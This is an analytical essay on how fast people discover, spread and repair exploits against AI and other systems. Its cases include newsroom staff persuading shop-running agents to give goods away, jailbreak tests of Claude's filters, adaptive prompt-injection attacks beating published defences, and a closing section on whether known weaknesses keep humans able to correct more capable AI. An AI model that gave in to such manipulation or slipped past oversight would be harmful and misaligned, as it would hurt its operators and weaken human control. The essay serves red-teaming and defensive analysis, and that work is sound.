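Anthropic and Andon Labs responded by adding a second agent to act as the shop's chief executive and keep the first one to its budget. This worked at the Journal until staff persuaded both agents to make everything free again. In Anthropic's own offices, where the project had continued with newer models and better tools for tracking costs, loss-making weeks mostly stopped. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

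The second agent accounts for only part of the improvement, because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought that fixed procedures had helped more, such as making the shop agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The models in these shops are now more than a year old, so newer agents may be harder to manipulate. But the customers wanted snacks and amusement and had little reason to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to defend against.

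## Why do some exploits take minutes and others years?

People find an exploit quickly when many of them can try with little effort, see at once whether an attempt worked, and reach the weakness by doing something they might have tried anyway. KataGo's weakness with rings of stones lasted for years because hardly anybody plays in a way that exposes it. In the table, "unknown" means nobody seems to have published the figure.

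| System | Who was trying | Discovery | Spread | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response program in a market experiment | People playing alone | Within a few rounds | Not tested | Not tested | Strong, though some early leads were luck |
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot | Professionals and the public | Within 9 days and about 1,000 games | Unknown | About 3 days for one weakness | Fair: developer's account |
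| OpenAI Five | 3,193 teams | First win after 6 hours and 459 games | A handful of teams | Unknown | Good on wins, weak on learning |
| Libratus | 4 professionals | None known in 20 days and 120,000 hands | None known | Overnight | Good, but there may have been little to find |
| KataGo (cyclic attack) | The public, then a program | None known in 3 years of public play; 2,223 chip-days for the program | One expert copied it, probably within weeks; total unknown | 3–5 months for one adversary; incomplete after 17 months | Good on the program, weak on people |
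| Spam filters | Spammers | Within a week for some new techniques at Hotmail | Unknown | About an hour to retrain | Fair: no count of attempts |
| Timber Hill's trading program | Two day traders | Unknown; perhaps a few trades | Little | More than 4 months | Good on trades, weak on discovery |
| Ethereum relay | One attacker or group | At most about 6.5 months | Public explanation within 9 hours | Patch within 4 hours of public notice | Good: timed records |
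| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Publishers and political parties | Unknown; clear evidence after 9 months | Several countries | Partial, after more than a year | Fair: internal documents |
| AI search tools | A reporter; a paid service | Under 24 hours; 88 minutes | Sold commercially | Unknown | Weak: one test of each |
| Claude with filters, public test | 339 people | About 5 days; 3,700 hours over the whole week | Unknown | Unknown | Good: counted messages |
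| GPT-5.5 | Government experts | About 6 hours | Unknown | Several updates, final effect unverified | Weak: one search |
| Newsroom shop agent | Nearly 70 journalists | More than 140 messages | Within days | Staff got past it | Fair: press account |

### Who is searching, and what an attempt costs

A large group of players can find exploits that the best players miss. Professionals who lost to OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot expected Sumail, the top one-on-one player, to find a way to beat it. According to OpenAI, he lost 6–0 to the current version and called it unbeatable. At the same championship, members of the public found three kinds of exploit. They played over 1,000 games, while the professionals played 30, including three that Sumail played against an older version.

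The timing of discoveries also depends on when people start looking. In the bug bounty programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, most discoveries came in a burst within weeks of launch. But Twitter's programme received reports of flaws at an almost constant rate, and reports to VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its programme opened. Maillart and colleagues suggest that publicity or changes to the programmes may explain these exceptions.

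Some attempts take far more time and effort than others. A full game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, so one serious attempt against OpenAI Five could take a team of five nearly four hours of combined effort. A spammer can send a test message to a free account in seconds. Software makes attempts even quicker and easier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes researchers at the AI Security Institute sending one AI system thousands of automated questions before it complied. Quicker, easier attempts raise r, the number of attempts per day in the waiting-time formula.

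A large reward attracts more searchers but may not keep them. Maillart and colleagues found that later bugs paid more on average, but the chance of finding another fell faster than the payment rose. Suppose each further bug is 30% less likely to turn up and pays 20% more. The expected reward for continuing is then 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times its previous value, so a researcher does better by moving to a new programme. The size of the prize also affects how long people prepare. They made quick $1,000 trades against Timber Hill's program but spent months planning for $20 million on Ethereum.

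### Feedback and change

The best evidence concerns feedback. In one experiment, people found it harder to get past a spam filter when it gave random false answers. Dürsch and colleagues similarly added random variation to the programs' choices in their duopoly experiment, because people in a pilot had guessed the programs' rules too easily.

In another version of the experiment, players who could see only the previous round made slightly less on average against the best-response program than players who could see the whole history (49.2 units compared with 52.0). This is consistent with a longer record making a program easier to steer, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

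Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's answer usually shows within seconds whether a trick worked, while a poker player may need thousands of hands to tell a real weakness from luck. Unclear feedback can also change how people search for weaknesses. In the duopoly, over 40% of first-time players experimented heavily in the early rounds against the two programs that adjusted most slowly, compared with 25% against the best-response program. In the spam experiment, people who kept failing spent less time on their next attempt. People may explore more when a system responds slowly and give up when every attempt fails.

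A fixed system lets an attacker build on everything learned so far. This helped greatly in the attack on KataGo, where Wang and colleagues could train against their own copy of the network for as long as they liked without anyone noticing or responding. The poker professionals had no copy of Libratus, which also changed every night. But a fixed system can still be hard to exploit, as the Generals.io program was over two months, and an adaptive one can be easy to exploit if people can predict how it will adapt.

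### Old tricks and distant weaknesses

An attacker can skip most of the search if a trick from an older system still works on a new one. One AI model lasted ten minutes against an expert and another lasted seven hours, mainly because a publicly known attack worked only on the first. An operator can reduce this advantage by looking for tricks already in circulation. According to the AI Security Institute, some companies do this through bounty programmes for ways past their safeguards.

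A new exploit is harder to find when the weakness lies far from the system's ordinary behaviour. KataGo misjudged when to pass, which it has to do in almost every game, and it misjudged large rings, which almost never arise. Wang and colleagues' adversary needed the equivalent of 20.4 days on one chip to learn to exploit the passing, and 2,223 days, about 109 times as long, to learn the cyclic attack, which exploits the rings. The cyclic attack also took longer because the adversary had to beat a patched KataGo that searched ahead.

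Because self-play trains away the easy exploits, whatever survives is likely to be somewhere that neither the program nor its usual opponents ever go.

Spammers can see from legitimate mail what gets through, so they have a much better idea of where to look than Go players, who had nothing comparable to point them towards building rings. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) tracked the features of spam over ten quarters. The value of a representative feature moved almost steadily towards its value in legitimate mail, while the legitimate value hardly changed.

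### How a known exploit spreads

Once somebody has found an exploit, its spread depends on who talks to whom. Let s be the share of users who know a trick, and suppose each of them tells c randomly chosen users a day. A fraction 1 − s of those listeners are hearing it for the first time, so

growth in s per day = c × s × (1 − s).

A trick spreads slowly at first because few people know it, fastest when half of users know it, and slowly again when few are left to tell. The odds that a user knows it, s/(1 − s), grow by a factor of e^c every day.

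Suppose a bike-hire app has 10,000 customers and refunds any ride on which the customer reports a flat tyre. One customer discovers this, and everybody who knows tells one person a day, so c = 1. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and reach 1 to 1 after

ln(9,999) ≈ 9.2 days.

Halfway through that time, only 1% of customers know. The share then climbs from 10% to 90% in 4.4 days, so a company that waits for a noticeable rise in refunds has little time left to act.

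Secrecy lowers c. Tricks that require skill also spread more slowly, because some of the people who hear about them can't use them. Suppose the app asks for a photo of the tyre, only one customer in five can fake one, and only people who use the trick pass it on. If u is the share of customers using it, growth becomes c × u × (0.2 − u), and u can't exceed 20%.

| Version of the trick | Time until 100 customers use it | Time until half of those able to use it do |
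|---|---|---|
| Open and easy | 4.6 days | 9.2 days |
| Users tell a quarter as many people | 18 days | 37 days |
| One customer in five has the skill | 23 days | 38 days |
| Both | 93 days | 152 days |

A public post can remove most of the delay. If the first customer's post reaches 1,000 people at once, half of all customers will know the easy version after 2.2 days. Publishing a tool removes the need for skill. In 1996, for example, reported intrusions surged when a script for the phf flaw came out. But the strategy against OpenAI Five still required a skilled team even after players had discussed it online.

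Software flaws fit the model's prediction about secrecy. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite Bilge and Dumitraş's finding that the volume of attacks on secretly exploited flaws rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites research by Arora and colleagues in which disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch each increased attacks in the short run. But these are counts of attacks, and they don't show how many people learned to exploit a flaw, because one person with a script can attack many computers. They also can't test the part of the model about personal contact, since a disclosure reaches everybody at once.

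*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) provides a better test of the role of personal contact. It analyzes 1.1 million matches of the shooting game PUBG, played in South Korea in March 2019, in which some players used banned software to aim automatically or see through walls. Such software isn't quite an exploit of the game itself, but it spreads in a similar way, because most people who use it didn't invent it.

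Kim and Tsvetkova counted how often players started cheating within a week of watching cheaters or being killed by them. They then swapped players' positions within each match 1,000 times to see how many such cases would arise by chance. Players who had only watched cheaters, or had only been killed by them, showed no sign of having picked up cheating this way. Among players who had experienced both at least twice, the number of cases clearly exceeded the number expected by chance.

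This contradicts the assumption that every contact is equally persuasive. Nearly 1.2 million players shared a match with a cheater that month, yet the company banned only 6,161 players for cheating, about 0.5% of that number. Many cheaters may have escaped detection. Kim and Tsvetkova also estimated when people began to cheat, and for about 70% of the banned players they used two days before the ban, so the timing is rough.

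People may want repeated evidence that others are doing something before they risk a ban for it. That would make spread much slower at the start. Suppose bike-hire customers each have seven random conversations about the app a week, and need to hear of the trick twice before they try it:

| Share who already know | Chance of hearing it at least once in a week | Chance of hearing it at least twice |
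|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 52% | 15% |

A risky trick could therefore stay within a small group for a long time and then spread quickly once the group reaches a certain size. A safe and obviously profitable trick, such as getting a free snack from an office shop, probably needs only one mention to spread.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

Experiments have isolated only a few of these factors. Ke and colleagues randomly assigned people to a filter with or without noise, so the noise must have caused the difference in results, at least for people with 20 attempts each. The duopoly and decoy experiments kept the game the same and changed how the program behaved, which is fairly good evidence that how a system responds matters.

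The evidence for the other factors comes from weaker comparisons. Bug bounty programmes with more researchers produced more finds, but a large programme may attract more researchers because it has more bugs. KataGo and Hotmail's filter differed in who attacked them, what an attempt required, what success was worth and how the owner could respond, so the difference between a week and three years can't be attributed to any one of these. An experiment could separate some of them by opening the same bot to randomly chosen groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people and varying the prize, but none of the cases here comes from such an experiment.

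### Why there is no single speed

Estimates of even a narrowly defined interval, such as the time from a software flaw's disclosure to the publication of attack code, can differ widely. Householder and colleagues found a median of 2 days, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days, about 300 times as long. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked only at flaws that somebody had exploited, many of them old, and their median leaves out cases in which the code appeared before the disclosure. An average over game bots, filters and chatbots would depend even more on which cases it included.

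Many searches also end without an exploit, so they have no finishing time to average. Most students didn't beat the strongest rock-paper-scissors bots within 300 rounds, and nobody knows whether they would have after 3,000 rounds, or ever. Leaving them out makes people look faster than they are, while counting 300 rounds as their discovery time assumes they were about to succeed. Davies, whose team produced the ten-minute and seven-hour figures for experts, calls the time an attack takes a rough metric.

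It also isn't always clear whether a figure measures the speed of a person or of their software. A program found the cyclic attack, and a person then learned it from the game records. The AI Security Institute's experts also use automated tools. With better software, the same person could be much faster next year without getting better at finding weaknesses.

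## How much exploitation should red-teamers expect after release?

Red-teamers should usually expect more exploitation after release than they managed themselves. A team that makes 3,000 attempts without a single success can't rule out 1,000 successes a day once the public makes a million attempts a day. Even that figure may be too low, because people learn from their attempts and share what works.

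An owner who releases a system because a test found nothing is usually relying on four assumptions:

- The testers resemble the people who will attack the system later.
- A fixed set of known attacks covers what those people will try.
- If no attack succeeded, the system is safe.
- Fixes will arrive before an exploit spreads.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a test's n attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, they all fail with chance (1 − p)^n, as in the waiting-time formula. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

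(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean attempts, p could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the public then makes a million similar attempts a day, up to about 1,000 could succeed. The testers would need three million clean attempts to bring that ceiling down to one success a day.

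The ceiling isn't a forecast, since p could be much lower or even zero. Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three here and warns against concluding from zero events that the drug doesn't cause the side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

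The rule applies to hours as well as attempts. In 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's prototype filters, 183 people found no universal jailbreak, so by the rule the true rate could be as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, people would find about four in the 3,700 hours of the later public test. One person found a universal jailbreak, which is within that limit. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic made the filters less strict between the two tests.

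### Attackers who repeat what works

The calculation assumes that the public tries the same mix of things as the testers did. Suppose a chatbot is safe for 9,999 out of 10,000 kinds of request, but gives harmful help half the time for the remaining kind. Averaged over all requests, p is 0.005%, and a test of 3,000 random attempts would find no harmful responses 86% of the time.

A million random attempts on the day of release would then produce about 50 successes, well under the ceiling of 1,000. But if each of those 50 people tells 100 others, who each try the same request once, about 2,500 of those 5,000 extra attempts will succeed. The testers correctly calculated a limit on the average p, but people who know the trick can succeed far more often than that.

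*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast rare harmful behaviour from a small test. Researchers estimate how likely each query was to produce the behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They then look at how this probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, and extend the trend to rarer queries. A test of 1,000 queries can give an estimate for the worst query in 100,000. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test, so they would probably miss a kind of attack that nobody had thought to include.

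### Known attacks and new ones

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection would stop attackers who changed their method in response to the defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

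The table shows some of the results for AI agents. The known attack is one fixed text from a standard test. PIGuard is a filter that looks for hidden instructions, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions.

| Model and added defence | Known attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
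| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The last column leaves out the cases in which the search failed. These models are over a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between the two kinds of test matters more. For example, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence looks perfectly safe when tested only on the known attack.

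Persistence could account for some of the gap, because the search could make up to 800 attempts at each task. If the zeros come from the same 80 tasks as the search results, p could be as high as 3/80, or 3.75%, by the rule of three. At that rate, half of attackers would succeed within 19 attempts, even if they learned nothing.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to beat, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. The attackers' success rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary users would succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, but filters can also make an agent less useful. PIGuard resisted attacks better than most, yet it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

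The researchers also left out one kind of defence because their search would have failed against it in most of the test cases. This defence makes an agent settle its plan before reading any outside text, so nothing in the text can change which actions the agent takes. An owner can trust this restriction without first seeing thousands of attacks fail, but it suits only a limited set of tasks.

### Testers and attackers

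A small team can't easily stand in for the public. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios used to compare people with the automated search, the participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This compares a crowd with one method. A scenario counted as beaten if anyone beat it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search ran only once. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The result is a good reason to expect trouble from a large public, but poor evidence that a human tester is better than an automated one.

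Attackers can also practise on other models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company with a weakly defended model should therefore test it with attacks that have beaten better-defended ones, because attackers can use them too.

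The amount of exploitation also depends on what attackers know. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes a contest in which 621 people registered to attack an AI email assistant, and teams made 370,724 attempts. Microsoft told the contestants which defences they faced, which is more than many testers know. But the overall winner would have liked to read the assistant's replies, and pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own accounts first.

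Success rates per attempt can mislead when the people making the attempts differ. In one scenario in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of attempts beat an unprotected model, and 23.8% beat the same model behind a filter. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The contest paid for the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations.

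### How fast owners fix what people find

If a system has a constant p and gets r attempts a day, the expected number of successes before a fix is

r × p × repair time in days.

Halving the repair time therefore helps as much as halving p. It helps even more if the exploit is spreading. If one person knows an exploit and the number who know it doubles every day, 16 people know it after four days and 256 after eight.

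Attackers may try to exploit a flaw before owners can install a fix. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes an Amazon report of an attempt to exploit them four days earlier, on 17 October. Details of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records the first suspicious request to the firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the release.

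Even so, early reports did not show widespread exploitation. OffSeq counted attempts from nine addresses in the first 48 hours, though its decoys could not record successful break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also found no mass attacks. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. There may have been few attackers, or owners may have patched or shut down their sites in time. Three months earlier, attack tools for a WordPress flaw had appeared within hours of its disclosure, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*.

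Finding more flaws before attackers do helps only if somebody can fix them. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. In Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

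The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Its accompanying dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported by 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own software.

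Even on Anthropic's figures, the gap between reported flaws and patches is large, and it has grown. The same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Between then and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The number of unpatched reports roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

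Some of those reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, and the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 he assessed. Accurate reports can be just as hard to keep up with. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports at once for radare2, a program one person maintains as a hobby, and spotting no false positives. The project's policy is to fix any known flaw within 24 hours. By comparison, Mozilla had over 100 developers working for about two months on a Firefox release with 271 such fixes.

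Companies with plenty of engineers have moved faster. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Short repair times at such companies are a poor guide to how fast volunteer projects can respond.

### Software flaws and learned behaviour

An ordinary software flaw is in particular lines of code, so a programmer who corrects those lines properly removes it for good. The programmer can check the fix by running the old attack and examining the other routes to the same code. Getting the fix to users is often the slow part. The PHP flaws affected versions going back to 5.4, released in 2012, and each site's owner or host had to install the update. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how many people have installed them.

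These difficulties are largely reversed for learned behaviour. A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for every user at once, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. It has to retrain the model or add a filter, then find out which variations of the attack the change stops. KataGo's developer blocked one version of the cyclic attack, and new versions appeared. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with an AI model trained to resist prompt injection. Known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. A change can also affect harmless use, as when Anthropic's fix to Fable 5 blocked more ordinary programming requests. Open-weight models have both difficulties, since there is no faulty line to correct and the developer can't change the copies people already have.

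The distinction isn't absolute, because software patches can be incomplete too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to patch six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models have come out since, but an owner who uses AI to shorten repair time still needs to test the patches.

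### Staged release and bounties

Releasing a system to a small share of users first limits the damage while the owner learns more about p. Suppose 1% of the public gets access and makes 10,000 attempts a day. If p is 0.1%, about ten attempts a day will succeed, instead of 1,000 with full release. If none of the 300,000 attempts in the first month succeeds, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on p to 1 in 100,000. Full release could then bring up to ten successes a day from similar attempts.

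A staged release works only if the owner notices successful exploits. Someone who finds a profitable exploit during the first stage may keep quiet and wait for full release, when it will be worth more. The first users may also include few skilled attackers, especially if the owner picks them for being trustworthy. Everyone else has to wait for the product. A major update also partly resets the count of failed exploit attempts, because those attempts were against the old version.

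Bounties and contests bring in more kinds of attacker before release, at a low cost per attempt. Microsoft's contest drew 370,724 attempts for a prize pool of $10,000, or less than three cents each. Microsoft then opened a second contest so that people could attack its strengthened defences, which included a blocklist based on attacks that had succeeded in the first.

Contests and bounties require people to check the reports as well as money for prizes, and that work can pile up quickly. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Glasswing's 37,966 candidate flaws. A bounty may also pay less than using the exploit would, as on Ethereum, and contests teach attack skills to people who may later use them without permission. For a system that could do serious harm, these are reasons to start with a small group of vetted experts. An automated shop assistant that might give away snacks can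 probably go straight to a public contest.

### What a test report should include

Red-teamers can't predict how many people will attack a system, but they can give its owner the figures needed for an estimate. The table uses an invented test of a travel company's booking agent.

| What to report | Example | What it helps the owner judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and successes | 12,000 attempts, 4 successes | The likely range of p |
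| Expert hours | 180 hours by six people, including 40 of planning | How much effort an attacker would need |
| Attackers' knowledge | Knew about the filters and saw every reply, but had no copy of the model | Whether real attackers could know more |
| Time to first success | 31 expert hours | How soon trouble might start |
| Repair time | 5 days from report to fix | How long an exploit could spread |
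| Results after the fix | Old attacks failed; a new one took 70 hours | Whether the fix covers variations |

A report also needs to define success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many had taken their criteria from earlier datasets or automated judges without spelling them out. In its test of eight such judges on the same outputs, the choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

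Attempts can also be hard to count when attackers build on earlier replies. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an agent that refused a request but disclosed protected information later in the same attack. Counting each message separately would have recorded the refusal but missed how it led to the success. It's better to count complete attacks, each with a fixed goal, and record their steps.

Effort is easier to report than many companies make it look. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a privacy test of search data, lists 283 hours of work and 93 hits, or 3.0 hours per hit. Excluding the 98 hours of strategy and planning gives 2.0 hours per hit, which is closer to what someone copying the method might need. One of the two directions of attack produced no hits in 32 hours, but by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as one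 hit every 11 hours.

Test results after a fix are informative only if the testers look for new attacks as well as repeat the old ones, as KataGo's repairs showed.

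## Does fast adaptation give people leverage over more capable AI?

Knowing a system's weaknesses gives people some leverage over it, but probably not much over an AI that is more capable than they are at most things. People have beaten very strong programs when they could try repeatedly, see the results and lose little by failing. They may have none of these advantages against a capable agent that acts in the world.

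The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. Very capable systems still have blind spots.
2. People find those blind spots, or learn about them from whoever did, in time to use them.
3. This knowledge lets people correct or stop the system.

If all three are true, people keep some oversight leverage, the power to correct, constrain or stop an AI system. Go provides the best evidence for the first two, because a strong amateur learned to beat programs that no professional can beat in ordinary play. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) adds that a team at DeepMind separately found a way to beat AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo and its rivals adapted. But that version of AlphaZero was only about as good as a human expert.

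The Go results don't test the third premise, because beating KataGo doesn't stop it or change what it does. A protest against driverless taxis is a better test.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns against cars and for public transport, stopped driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group discovered the trick by accident. One member told Disconnect, a technology blog, that a few of them had seen a disabled car with a cone on it during a mass bicycle ride. They weren't sure whether the cone had disabled the car or somebody had put it there afterwards as a warning, so they tried it, according to an account quoted in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023).

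The group published a video just before California's utilities regulator was due to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services. Mission Local (2023) went out with four members on 8 July and watched them stop three cars. On their best night that week, they had stopped about ten. One of their tweets already had 4.6 million views, but KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) attributes only dozens of incidents to the group over several months. The exploit needed no skill, but few of the millions of people who knew about it seem to have used it.

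The companies sent crews to free the cars, sometimes within ten minutes. Waymo called the protest vandalism, said the activists misunderstood how its cars worked, and promised to report interference to the police. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Cruise said the cones had little impact on its fleet. Cruise's claim is plausible. The two companies ran roughly 400 cars at night, so if ten cars each lost an hour of a ten-hour night, the companies lost 10 of 4,000 car-hours, or 0.25%.

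Neither Waymo nor Cruise told KQED why a cone stopped its cars, and neither seems to have announced a repair. A repair would have been awkward, because a car with an unexpected object on its bonnet probably should stop. Ziwen Wan, who studied driverless-car software at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that designers make these cars very cautious because accidents would be so serious. As a result, ordinary objects can make a car stop when the road is safe. If Wan's explanation applies to Waymo and Cruise, whose software he did not study, the activists were relying on a safety feature. They would not have had this advantage over a machine that wasn't designed to stop in unclear situations.

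Stopping cars also gave the group no say in where or how the cars drove. The regulator postponed its vote until 10 August, which the group took as a sign that the campaign was working, and then approved the expansion by three votes to one. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's motor vehicle department used its legal power to make Cruise halve its fleet. That took about 150 cars off the streets at night, 15 times as many as the group had stopped on its best night.

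Cones remain an unreliable way to control a driverless car. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who blocks Waymo's cars with his own car, traps them with cones and throws eggs at them. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. Police linked him to about 30 incidents in about three months (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*), while Waymo's whole fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week.

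Waymo's cars have also failed to stop when they should. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). One passenger said the car "went through the cones and then sped up" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Nothing links the recall to the protests. But if some cars drive through cones, people can't count on a cone to stop a car in an emergency.

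### Agents whose errors people can't predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has a concept that directly opposes the hopeful argument. As Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains, an agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". This applies both to the agent's beliefs and to its plans:

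- **Beliefs.** You can't tell in which direction the agent's estimates are wrong. A superintelligent AI might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high.
- **Plans.** You can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's own goals better than the one it chooses.

Share prices are the closest familiar example of efficient beliefs. They often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether a large company's shares will rise or fall by 10% over the next month.

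An agent that was efficient relative to everyone could still make mistakes, so the first premise might be true of it. The second premise would be false, because nobody could identify a mistake early enough to use it.

A comment below the Arbital page gives a short argument that superintelligent AI would be efficient at everything. Suppose such an AI corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own errors better than people can. If people could predict one of its errors, the AI could too and would correct it, so no error that people could predict would remain.

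KataGo can't examine its own judgement of rings, and it couldn't read the forums where people discussed the problem. A general-purpose AI could read those forums, but it might struggle to correct a bias even after learning about it. KataGo's developer knew about the rings and could retrain the program, yet new versions of the attack still worked 17 months later.

KataGo was far stronger than any professional in ordinary play and still made an error that amateurs could predict. This counts against the claim, made in a reply below Arbital's page on efficiency, that an AI can't play superhuman chess unless it is efficient at chess. It doesn't refute the concept of efficiency, because Arbital makes a weaker claim. It says that no efficient agents are known outside very limited domains, such as noughts and crosses, and that even a chess program far stronger than any person may make a move that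 a person could improve on.

Efficiency is also hard to verify because it depends on what people know. As far as anyone knows, nobody in 2021 could reliably predict that KataGo would lose a ring of stones. By 2023, anyone who had read about the attack could predict it, even for unchanged versions of KataGo. Years without a known exploit therefore don't prove that a system is efficient, though a single repeatable exploit is enough to disprove it.

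Another commenter on the page objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. The commenter thought efficiency was a real threshold only for how hard it is for people "to do anything useful". If so, an AI could become dangerous well before it became efficient, and people might still find weaknesses to use against it during that time.

### What "superhuman" means

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who created KataGo, describes strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. Adam Gleave, who led the research on attacking KataGo, says his team has started calling them "typically superhuman".

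A program's win rate depends on whom it plays. Suppose a Go program wins 99.9% of its games against people who don't know a certain trick, but only one in 15 against people who do, as the strongest bot on a public Go server did against Kellin Pelrine. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, the program wins 99.8% of its games. If half of them know it, the same program wins 53%.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that a Go AI isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it. A critic replied that people had only carried out a strategy that a program had found using a lot of computing power. The post's author compared this to normal preparation, arguing that a chess player who used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings and beat him with it would still have won.

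The critic thought that questioning a simulation of Carlsen millions of times before the game would make the player's case borderline. The author answered that nobody can memorise every line a computer finds, so the player still has to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions.

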